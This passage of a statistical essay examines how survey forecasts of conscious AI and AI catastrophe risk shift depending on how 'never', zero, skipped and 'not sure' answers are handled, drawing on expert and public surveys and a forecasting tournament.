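The public gave "never" a higher probability than the researchers did, yet its 90% date was 2075, 25 years before the researchers' date of 2100. Anyone who gives "never" more than 10% has no correct year to enter at the 90% level, and over half of the public did so. If the people who got the fixed-probabilities form were as doubtful as everyone else, a "never" box would have changed the public's 90% median to "never". The median researcher's curve levels off at exactly 90%, so the researchers' date would have become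 "never" or some very distant year.

Going by the answers about "never", as many as half of the roughly 250 researchers who got this form should have had no 90% date. Most of these doubters seem to have made up an ordinary year rather than typing an absurd one in protest. Dreksler and colleagues dropped years of 9999 or later, but the published 90% median still includes 239 researchers.

The 50% date depends less on how "never" is handled. At most a quarter of the researchers gave "never" a probability above 50%. If all of them had entered years before 2050, changing their answers to "never" would move the median from 2050 to 2100, the upper quartile of the dates. If they had all entered years after 2050, the median would stay at 2050. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because a sceptic who has to invent a year is more likely to pick a late one.

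The mean of probabilities gives no 90% date. The researchers put an average of 28.7% on "never", so their combined curve levels off at 71.3% and doesn't reach 75%. The public's levels off at 63%. Even if the 62 of 582 researchers who skipped the question about "never" had all answered 0%, the average would still be 26%, too high for the curve to reach 75%.

The researchers' median probability for "never" was 10%, while their mean was 29%. The two differ so much because the answers were widely spread, with a quarter of the researchers giving "never" 1% or less and a quarter giving it 50% or more. Quoting only the median makes the field look nearly convinced that conscious AI will arrive, while quoting only the mean makes moderate doubt look typical.

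Readers also mistake these medians for head counts. *AI and Consciousness*, a book by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, says the survey found that 25% of AI researchers expect AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expect it by 2100. Those figures are the median researcher's probabilities. The quartiles in the supplement show that between a quarter and a half of the researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2034, and between a half and three-quarters did so by 2100, so the book's 70% could be right by coincidence.

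### Two ways the fitted curves lose sceptics

To combine the two forms, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They had planned to use gamma curves but switched to more flexible ones that can match all three answers. They tried up to four families of curve for each person and kept the first that came within a year, or within one percentage point, of every answer.

The description of the method doesn't mention the answers about "never", and the results show that the fitted curves ignore them. On average, researchers gave a 71.3% chance that conscious AI will ever exist, but their average fitted curve reaches 71% by 2100, 79% by 2150 and 83% by 2200. The problem is worse on the fixed-probabilities form, where the average is 77% by 2100 and 90% by 2200.

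The fitting also excludes some sceptics. No curve passed the test for 109 respondents (8.9%), so Dreksler and colleagues left them out of this part of the analysis. For researchers and the public together, the average probability for 2100 on the fixed-years form was 59% in the raw answers and 65% in the fitted curves. Since the remaining curves match the answers closely, the people left out must account for the difference. Their average for 2100 would have been about a third if all 109 had been on this form, and lower if fewer had been.

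An analyst can avoid both losses by starting from the raw fixed-years averages and the answers about "never". The researchers' averages are 34% by 2034 and 61% by 2100. If the combined curve rises between those points in the same way as the fitted one does, it gives these dates:

| Combined forecast of the AI researchers | Fitted curves | Raw answers, with 29% on "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance | about 2050 | about 2060 |
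| Date if ever | – | about 2036 |
| 90% chance | after 2200 | never |

The change at 50% is modest and comes partly from adding back the missing sceptics and partly from using only the fixed-years form. The shape of the curve between 2034 and 2100 is an assumption. A straight line between the two points would give 2073 for the 50% date and 2038 for the "if ever" date. The last row does not depend on the shape of the curve.

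All these figures describe the people who took part. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation did, which is too few to set worst-case bounds for the field as a whole. The invitation said the survey was about AI but didn't mention consciousness, so strong views on consciousness can't have influenced who opened it.

### 2038 or 2050

A smaller survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), makes it easy to calculate when participants expected conscious AI to arrive, assuming it ever does. Early in 2025, Caviola and Saad questioned 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Participants gave the probability that one would exist by each of five specified years, and separately the probability that anyone would ever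 create one. All but one participant answered the second question.

| Probability that a digital mind exists by | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 73% |
| Mean | 8.3% | 25.5% | 39.8% | 48.8% | 62.6% | 70.7% |

The medians reach 50% in 2050. The date if ever is where they reach half of 73%, or 36.5%. That level lies between the figures for 2030 and 2040, and a straight line between them gives

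2030 + 10 × (36.5 − 20) / (40 − 20) ≈ 2038

The means give almost the same date if ever, 2037, and a 50% date of about 2054.

Both 2038 and 2050 are correct, but the 2038 date assumes that a digital mind will eventually be created. The panel thinks a digital mind is as likely as not to exist by 2050. It gives only a 36.5% chance of one by 2038, but thinks that if one is ever created, it is as likely to happen before 2038 as after.

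The 2038 date is not the one to expect if nothing gets in the way. The barrier participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that comes first, and that kind of risk makes the date if ever earlier. A catastrophe is most likely to prevent late arrivals, so the cases in which conscious AI does arrive are mostly early ones. In the example above of a machine that a war or a ban might prevent, the expert's curve gets halfway to its ceiling after 46 years, but would take 69 years without that risk.

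Caviola and Saad also asked whether digital minds are possible in principle, which makes it possible to divide the panel's "never" into two parts. The mean probability that they are possible was 86.4%, so on average the participants gave

- 13.6% to digital minds being impossible,
- 15.7% to their being possible but never created (86.4% − 70.7%),
- 70.7% to somebody creating one.

More than half of this panel's doubt therefore concerns what people will do and what will happen to them. Besides catastrophe, participants mentioned regulation, a technological setback, and a decision not to create beings that people would have obligations to. Those who doubted that conscious AI is possible questioned whether running the right computation is enough for experience, or suggested that experience might need living tissue. The division is approximate. One commenter pointed out that "possible" could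 mean logically possible or possible under the laws of nature, and people who took it in the first sense would have given a higher number.

The panel's average doubt is almost identical to that of the AI researchers:

| Average probability that conscious AI first exists | AI researchers | US public | Caviola and Saad's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 61% | 58% | 63% |
| After 2100 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
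| Never | 29% | 37% | 29% |

(In the first two columns, the figures for 2100 come only from people who got the fixed-years form, while the figures for "never" come from both forms.)

In all three groups, most of the doubt that conscious AI will exist by 2100 is doubt that it will ever exist. The groups assign very little probability to it first appearing after 2100. An analyst would therefore misread most of this doubt by treating it as a sign of slow progress and extending the curve until it reaches 100% some centuries later.

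The medians for "never" differ much more, at 10% among the AI researchers and 27% on Caviola and Saad's panel. Many of the AI researchers are nearly certain that conscious AI will or won't be created, whereas most panel members have moderate doubts. Only eight of the panel's 66 members gave more than a 50% chance that no one will ever create a digital mind, while about a quarter of the AI researchers gave "never" at least a 50% chance.

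Caviola and Saad's panel is only partly comparable with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, because the panel's participants had to consider only digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. If people build conscious machines but none can ever feel more than an insect does, "never" would be the right answer to Caviola and Saad's question but the wrong answer to the one Dreksler and colleagues asked.

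Caviola and Saad recruited participants partly through digital-minds research groups, and they warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important are probably overrepresented. The median probability for 2040 was 50.5% among the digital-minds researchers, 50% among the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Because the groups differ so much, the choice of whom to invite could easily affect the combined forecast more than the treatment of "never" does.

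### Five years, ten years or "not sure"

Surveys of the general public have produced much earlier dates. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, and *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports its results for 2021 and 2023. When asked in 2023 to guess how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient, 20% of respondents said some already are, 10% said "never", and the other 70% gave a number of years.

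An answer of "already" is the mirror image of "never". It has a certain place in the order, before every future date, and leaving it out can only make the median later. The 2023 answers allow four different medians:

| Treatment | Percentile of the future dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Already" counted as zero years, "never" left out | 36th | 5 years |
| "Already" counted as zero years, "never" as infinity | 43rd | between 5 and 10 years |
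| Both left out | 50th | 10 years |
| "Already" left out, "never" counted as infinity | 57th | 10 years or more |

Only the second row uses every respondent's answer. Its median is the 43rd percentile of the numeric answers, because half of all respondents is the 20% who said "already" plus another 30%, and 30% is three-sevenths of the 70% who gave a number. The published figure of five years is too early as a median for the whole sample, but by less than five years. Leaving out both the "already" and "never" answers gives a later date than keeping both, because twice as many people said "already" as said "never".

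Answers to another AIMS question cast more doubt on the five-year figure than any of these choices. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% of respondents said yes, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure. On the question about years, they had no "not sure" option and were told to answer as if they "had to guess". Most of the 38% who were unsure presumably guessed, and their guesses counted towards the median like any other answer. Some people who think sentient AI is impossible probably gave a number too, since 24% ruled it out on the question about possibility but 10% did so on the question about years.

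As in the experiments on offering "don't know", the option changes what a survey seems to have found. Answers to the question about years suggest that the public expects sentient AI very soon, but on the question about possibility, fewer than four in ten respondents think it can exist.

A later wave repeated the possibility question. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes two samples from late 2024, one nationally representative and one from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

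| Is sentient AI possible? | Yes | No | Not sure | Yes, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% | 24% | 38% | 62% |
| 2024, nationally representative (1,099 people) | 35% | 25% | 40% | 58% |
| 2024, Prolific (1,510 people) | 41% | 25% | 34% | 62% |

Opinion hardly changed between the two national surveys, and the small fall in the last column could be sampling error. The two samples from 2024 better illustrate the effect of changing the denominator. In each, 25% said that sentient AI is impossible. Excluding "not sure" answers raises that share to 42% in the national sample and 38% in the Prolific sample. The national sample then looks more sceptical, but only because more of its members were undecided.

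The samples also differed on whether sentient AI exists today. In the national sample, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. On Prolific, the figures were 11%, 64% and 25%. Excluding people who were not sure, 27% of the national sample and 15% of the Prolific sample said yes. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their US public through Prolific, so their figure for the share who believe sentient AI already exists may be lower than a national sample would give.

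Pauketat and colleagues sum up the AIMS series by writing that the US public expects sentient AI, along with several other kinds of advanced AI, within two to five years. This overstates what people expect, since 25% said sentient AI is impossible and 40% were unsure. Two to five years is the answer people give when a survey requires them to name a number. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions a further wave from 2025 but gives no results from it.

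### Counting the undecided among philosophers

Philosophers and consciousness researchers have thought about AI consciousness more than most AI researchers have, but surveys of them have mostly asked whether future AI could be conscious, not when. Such surveys have no median date for "never" answers to distort, but their percentages can still change depending on whether undecided respondents are included in the total.

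The best-known figure comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. One question asked which groups, such as cats, fish, plants and AI systems, have some conscious members. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) puts the share who accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems are conscious at 3% for current systems and 39% for future ones.

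The other 61% includes philosophers who were undecided or gave some other answer, as well as those who think AI will never be conscious, because the survey counts all these replies in the total. Only 95% said that adult humans are conscious. Very few of the remaining 5% can believe that no adult human is conscious, so most of them probably rejected the question or left it blank. Dividing 39% by 95% would give future AI 41% among those who answered in the ordinary way.

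The survey's total also excludes philosophers who skipped the question about consciousness or replied that they were "insufficiently familiar" with the issue. If they made up a tenth of those who saw the question, then 35% of everyone who saw it accepted future AI as conscious, and the worst-case bounds run from 35% to 45%.

In their first survey, in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers had counted skipped and "unfamiliar" answers in the total. Leaving these answers out makes every view look more popular, even if nobody has changed their mind. To compare results over time, they therefore recalculated the 2020 results with these answers included, using only similar philosophy departments.

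Who saw the question also matters. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The question about other minds was one of 60 additional questions, each shown to a random sixth of the participants, about 300 people. Typically, another 800 or so saw an additional question because they chose to answer more than the required number. The roughly 700 participants who never saw the question about other minds therefore did not decline to answer it, and most of the roughly 1,100 who saw it had volunteered for extra questions.

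Before the results came out, 59 forecasters on Metaculus predicted the figure for future AI (Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*). Their combined estimate was 52.7%, and the result was 39.19%. They may simply have misjudged philosophers, but the choice of denominator can also produce a gap this large. If a quarter of the answers had been undecided and the survey had left them out, the published figure would have been about 52%, close to the forecast.

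Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers got the same 39% in a more recent survey of people close to consciousness research. They collected 247 responses from people they recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 14 respondents (6%) selected current AI systems as a group with some conscious members, and 97 (39%) selected future AI systems. The question had no option for agnostics.

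The other 150 people left future AI unselected, and the result doesn't show how many of them think conscious AI is impossible and how many don't know. The share who rule it out could be anywhere from zero to 61%. In the national AIMS sample, undecided people outnumbered those who said "no" by 40 to 25. If the 150 were divided in the same proportion, 23% of the conference sample would rule out conscious AI. Consciousness researchers may well be more decided than the public, so the real share could be much higher.

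The 39% result in both surveys is weak evidence that the philosophers and the conference participants agree. The philosophers could explicitly reject each option or say they were undecided, while the conference participants could only select an option or leave it unselected.

Dreksler and colleagues cite the PhilPapers survey and a 2022 survey of consciousness researchers by Francken and colleagues as broadly in line with their finding that conscious AI is unlikely today but possible later. That reading is safe because it requires only that a substantial minority accept the possibility. The stronger claim that most philosophers think AI will never be conscious would require a count of those who reject the possibility.

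The choice of denominator also affects results on questions about the consequences of AI consciousness. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 42% of practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI models will ever need protections similar to human rights, 17% rejected it less strongly and 21% were neutral. The share who rejected the claim is therefore 59% if neutral answers are included in the denominator and 75% if they are left out.

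## Effect on estimates of AI risk

A person who thinks AI will never cause a catastrophe can answer a question about risk with 0%, which an analyst can average with the other answers. No percentage means "don't know", so people without a view may leave the box blank, write 50%, or write a token small number such as 1% to mean "unlikely".

An answer of 0% is the lowest possible probability, just as "never" is the latest possible date. Deleting such answers can therefore only raise the median risk estimate or leave it unchanged.

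Some survey forms can lead respondents to enter zero for small probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with a menu that went up in steps of 1%. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million had to choose between 0%, which suggests certainty that it won't happen, and 1%, which is 10,000 times their estimate.

### Seven zeros in a forecasting tournament

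The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions) forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts.

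*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum analysis of the tournament data, reports that seven of the 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI were exactly 0%, six of them from superforecasters. The analysis leaves the zeros out of its averages because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but it supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". If so, their forecasts should be ranked lowest, and leaving them out makes the group look more worried than it was. The effect is largest for superforecasters, about 7% of whom answered 0%, compared with about 1% of the other participants.

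Another option is to replace the zeros. Hickman and Jacobs (2023) published *aggutils*, software for combining forecasts, after working on the tournament's data. Before taking the geometric mean of odds, the code in *R/agg.R* replaces each 0% with the 5th percentile of the other forecasts. For AI extinction by 2100, that percentile is about one in a million.

The table compares the three treatments. The forum analysis converts each forecast into a constant yearly risk, so the figures look very small, but a yearly risk of 0.0129% adds up to 1% by 2100. The last two columns are recalculated from the forum analysis's results.

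| Yearly risk of extinction from AI | Zeros left out | Zeros kept | Zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.115% | 0.115% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0129% or slightly less | 0.0129% or slightly less |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0% | 0.0038% |

Keeping the zeros lowers the mean by 4%. It moves the median only three or four places down the ordered list of answers, and the median may not change, because several people probably gave the round number 1%. The geometric mean of odds falls to zero, as it does whenever anyone answers 0%.

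Replacing the zeros with a positive number keeps the geometric mean from being zero, but the result depends on the number chosen. With the smallest forecast above zero, about one in 100 billion by 2100, the geometric mean is 0.0023%, less than half the figure when the zeros are left out. Using the 5th percentile instead gets no closer to what the seven people who answered zero believed, because it depends entirely on the other forecasts.

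In these data, the choice of average affects the estimate more than the choice of replacement. With the zeros left out, the mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains the anonymised forecasts, so anyone can test other treatments.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers in percent. It later asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

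| Median probability by 2100 | In percent | As "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique of the institute's later work, cites this result as evidence that a question's framing can change the answers enormously. One of the institute's researchers replied that the result shows a narrower problem, that very low probabilities are hard to measure. That seems right, but many questions about AI risk ask for such probabilities.

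The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A blank percentage box encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The list of examples encourages much smaller answers, since someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a baby becoming president has to give a probability below 1 in 10 million. With the "1 in X" format, some respondents may also mistake a larger X for a larger risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may make this mistake, taking 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

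Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is therefore a reliable measure of what the typical graduate believes. Most graduates seem to have thought extinction was unlikely, without having a number in mind. A planner can't use the 5% to decide how much to spend on prevention, because the same people's answers would have justified a budget 750,000 times smaller if the survey had used the other format.

This also changes which average is safer. The median is the safer choice for dates, but for small probabilities it can be the other way round. Suppose that one person in ten gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other nine mean "very unlikely":

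| What the nine write | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 2.0% |

The median changes by a factor of 600,000, but the mean changes by a factor of only about two because it depends mostly on the one worried person. The mean therefore reflects little of what the other nine think.

The institute did not run the "1 in X" test on the experts or superforecasters. They are probably less sensitive to the format, because many had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Some were also willing to give forecasts far below one in a million. But nobody knows how AI researchers, whose medians are often round numbers such as 5% or 10%, would answer in the "1 in X" format.

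A survey could reduce the problem by showing each answer in several forms, such as "5%, or 5 in 100, or 1 in 20", before the respondent confirms it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting risks to the public in several formats.

Recording "don't know" as 50% wrongly raises the mean estimate of AI risk when most people put the risk far lower. In a forecasting contest, one analyst whose work appears on a Rethink Priorities site replaced every forecast of exactly 50% with the average. The analyst called this method ad hoc, and for AI risk it would also erase the views of people who do think catastrophe is as likely as not.

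### Risk if the machine exists

Many surveys ask how dangerous a technology would be if it existed. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents assigned 18% to existential catastrophe.

The question went to everyone, including people who had just ticked "never" when asked for a date, and their answers count as much towards the 18% as anyone else's. The result describes how dangerous respondents think HLMI would be. To get the overall risk from HLMI, each person's answer has to be multiplied by the probability they give to HLMI ever existing:

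P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe given HLMI)

Müller and Bostrom's "never" counts imply an average P(HLMI) of 82% to 96%. Multiplying this by the 18% risk if HLMI is developed gives an overall risk of 15% to 17%, so the condition makes little difference in this survey. It would matter much more for a technology that respondents doubt will be developed.

That calculation multiplies two averages, which is correct only if people's doubts about HLMI are unrelated to how dangerous they think it would be. In general,

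mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

where the covariance is positive if people who are surer of HLMI also tend to consider it more dangerous, and negative if they tend to consider it less so. Medians have no such correction. Three invented experts show how far off the result can be:

| | HLMI ever exists | Catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
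| Expert B | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Expert C | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Mean | 47% | 34% | 4.2% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 10%, about six times the median overall risk. Multiplying the two means gives 16%, about four times the mean overall risk. Most of the error comes from C, who thinks HLMI would be very dangerous but hardly expects it to exist.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey the relationship may be the opposite, with people who expect HLMI sooner giving catastrophe a higher probability. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence had the earliest median date for HLMI and the highest mean probability of catastrophe, 24%. The Greek AI association and the most-cited AI authors had the latest median date and means of 6% and 8%. If individuals follow the same pattern, and if those who expect HLMI sooner are also more certain that it will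 come, the true average risk is somewhat higher than the product of the averages.

The 18% also depends on who replied, because these groups differ. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations, to correct for unequal response rates, lowers the mean probability of catastrophe from 18% to 12% and the combined probability of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from 31% to 25%. Both changes are larger than the effect of the "never" answers.

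If experts skip the question about catastrophe because they consider HLMI impossible, leaving them out of the average exaggerates the overall risk. Suppose eight of ten experts give HLMI a 90% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if HLMI exists. The other two say HLMI is impossible and skip the second question. The average overall risk is 9% among the eight. It is zero for the other two, however they would have answered the second question, so the average among all ten is 7.2%.

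The share of respondents above a threshold is especially easy to misread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a finding from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and correctly adds that this assumes AI that can outperform humans at all tasks. Without that assumption, the share could be much lower. A researcher who answered exactly 10% but sees a 5% chance that such AI will never exist would put the overall risk from it at 9.5%, which is below the threshold.

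### The AI Impacts extinction questions

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction without assuming HLMI. In 2023, they gave different respondents one of three versions of the question, each asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The last column gives the worst-case bounds on the mean for everyone who saw the question, assuming 9.7% skipped it, which was the highest skip rate of any question in the survey.

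| Cause | Answers | Median | Mean | Bounds on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 14.6% to 24.3% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 17.5% to 27.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 13.0% to 22.7% |

When answers are missing, a mean probability still has an upper bound, unlike a mean date, because no answer can be above 100%. If a share d of the answers is missing and the given answers have a mean of m, the lowest possible mean is (1 − d) × m and the highest is (1 − d) × m + d. The means would reach the upper bounds in the table only if everyone who skipped the question were certain of catastrophe, which is hard to believe. If they all thought the risk was zero, the means would fall by less than two percentage points.

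The same formula gives bounds on the mean for all the researchers contacted, 85% of whom did not take part. If all the non-participants had answered 0%, the mean for the version with a 100-year limit would be about 2.2%, which is a weak but informative lower bound. If they had all answered 100%, the mean would be 87%, which is too high to be a useful upper bound.

How far missing answers could move the median depends on how many people gave answers close to it. On the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 57.8% of respondents put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Up to 9.7% of answers are missing, but whatever they would have been, the median for everyone who saw the question would be at least 5% and below 10%.

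The difference between the two versions of the question is a bigger problem than the skipped answers. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the mention of losing control seems to have brought a particular danger to mind. The estimates depended partly on how the question was asked, as they did with the college graduates.

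Summaries can make the figures look more precise than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 14.4% mean as AI researchers' estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years". The question also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive, and at least half of the researchers who answered it gave 5% or less.

### "Not sure" in opinion polls

The share of the public who expect AI to do harm also depends on whether "not sure" answers count in the total. In an April 2025 report, Pew Research Center asked US adults whether the increased use of AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally. A third had no view, even though personal harm is a much milder risk than extinction.

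| | Harm | Benefit | Not sure | Harm, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 43% | 24% | 33% | 64% |
| AI experts | 15% | 76% | 9% | 16% |

Fewer than half of Americans expect AI to harm them, but nearly two-thirds of Americans with a view do. Leaving out the undecided adds 21 points to the public's figure and about one to the experts', which widens the gap between the two groups from 28 points to 48.

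Readers can make this correction only if the pollster publishes the number of undecided people. In Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, one question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to the passage that Müller and Bostrom quote, about half of "those responding" called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The passage doesn't give the number who responded. If it was 40, the share of all 67 who considered the risk negligible could be from about 30% to 70%, depending on the views of the other 27.
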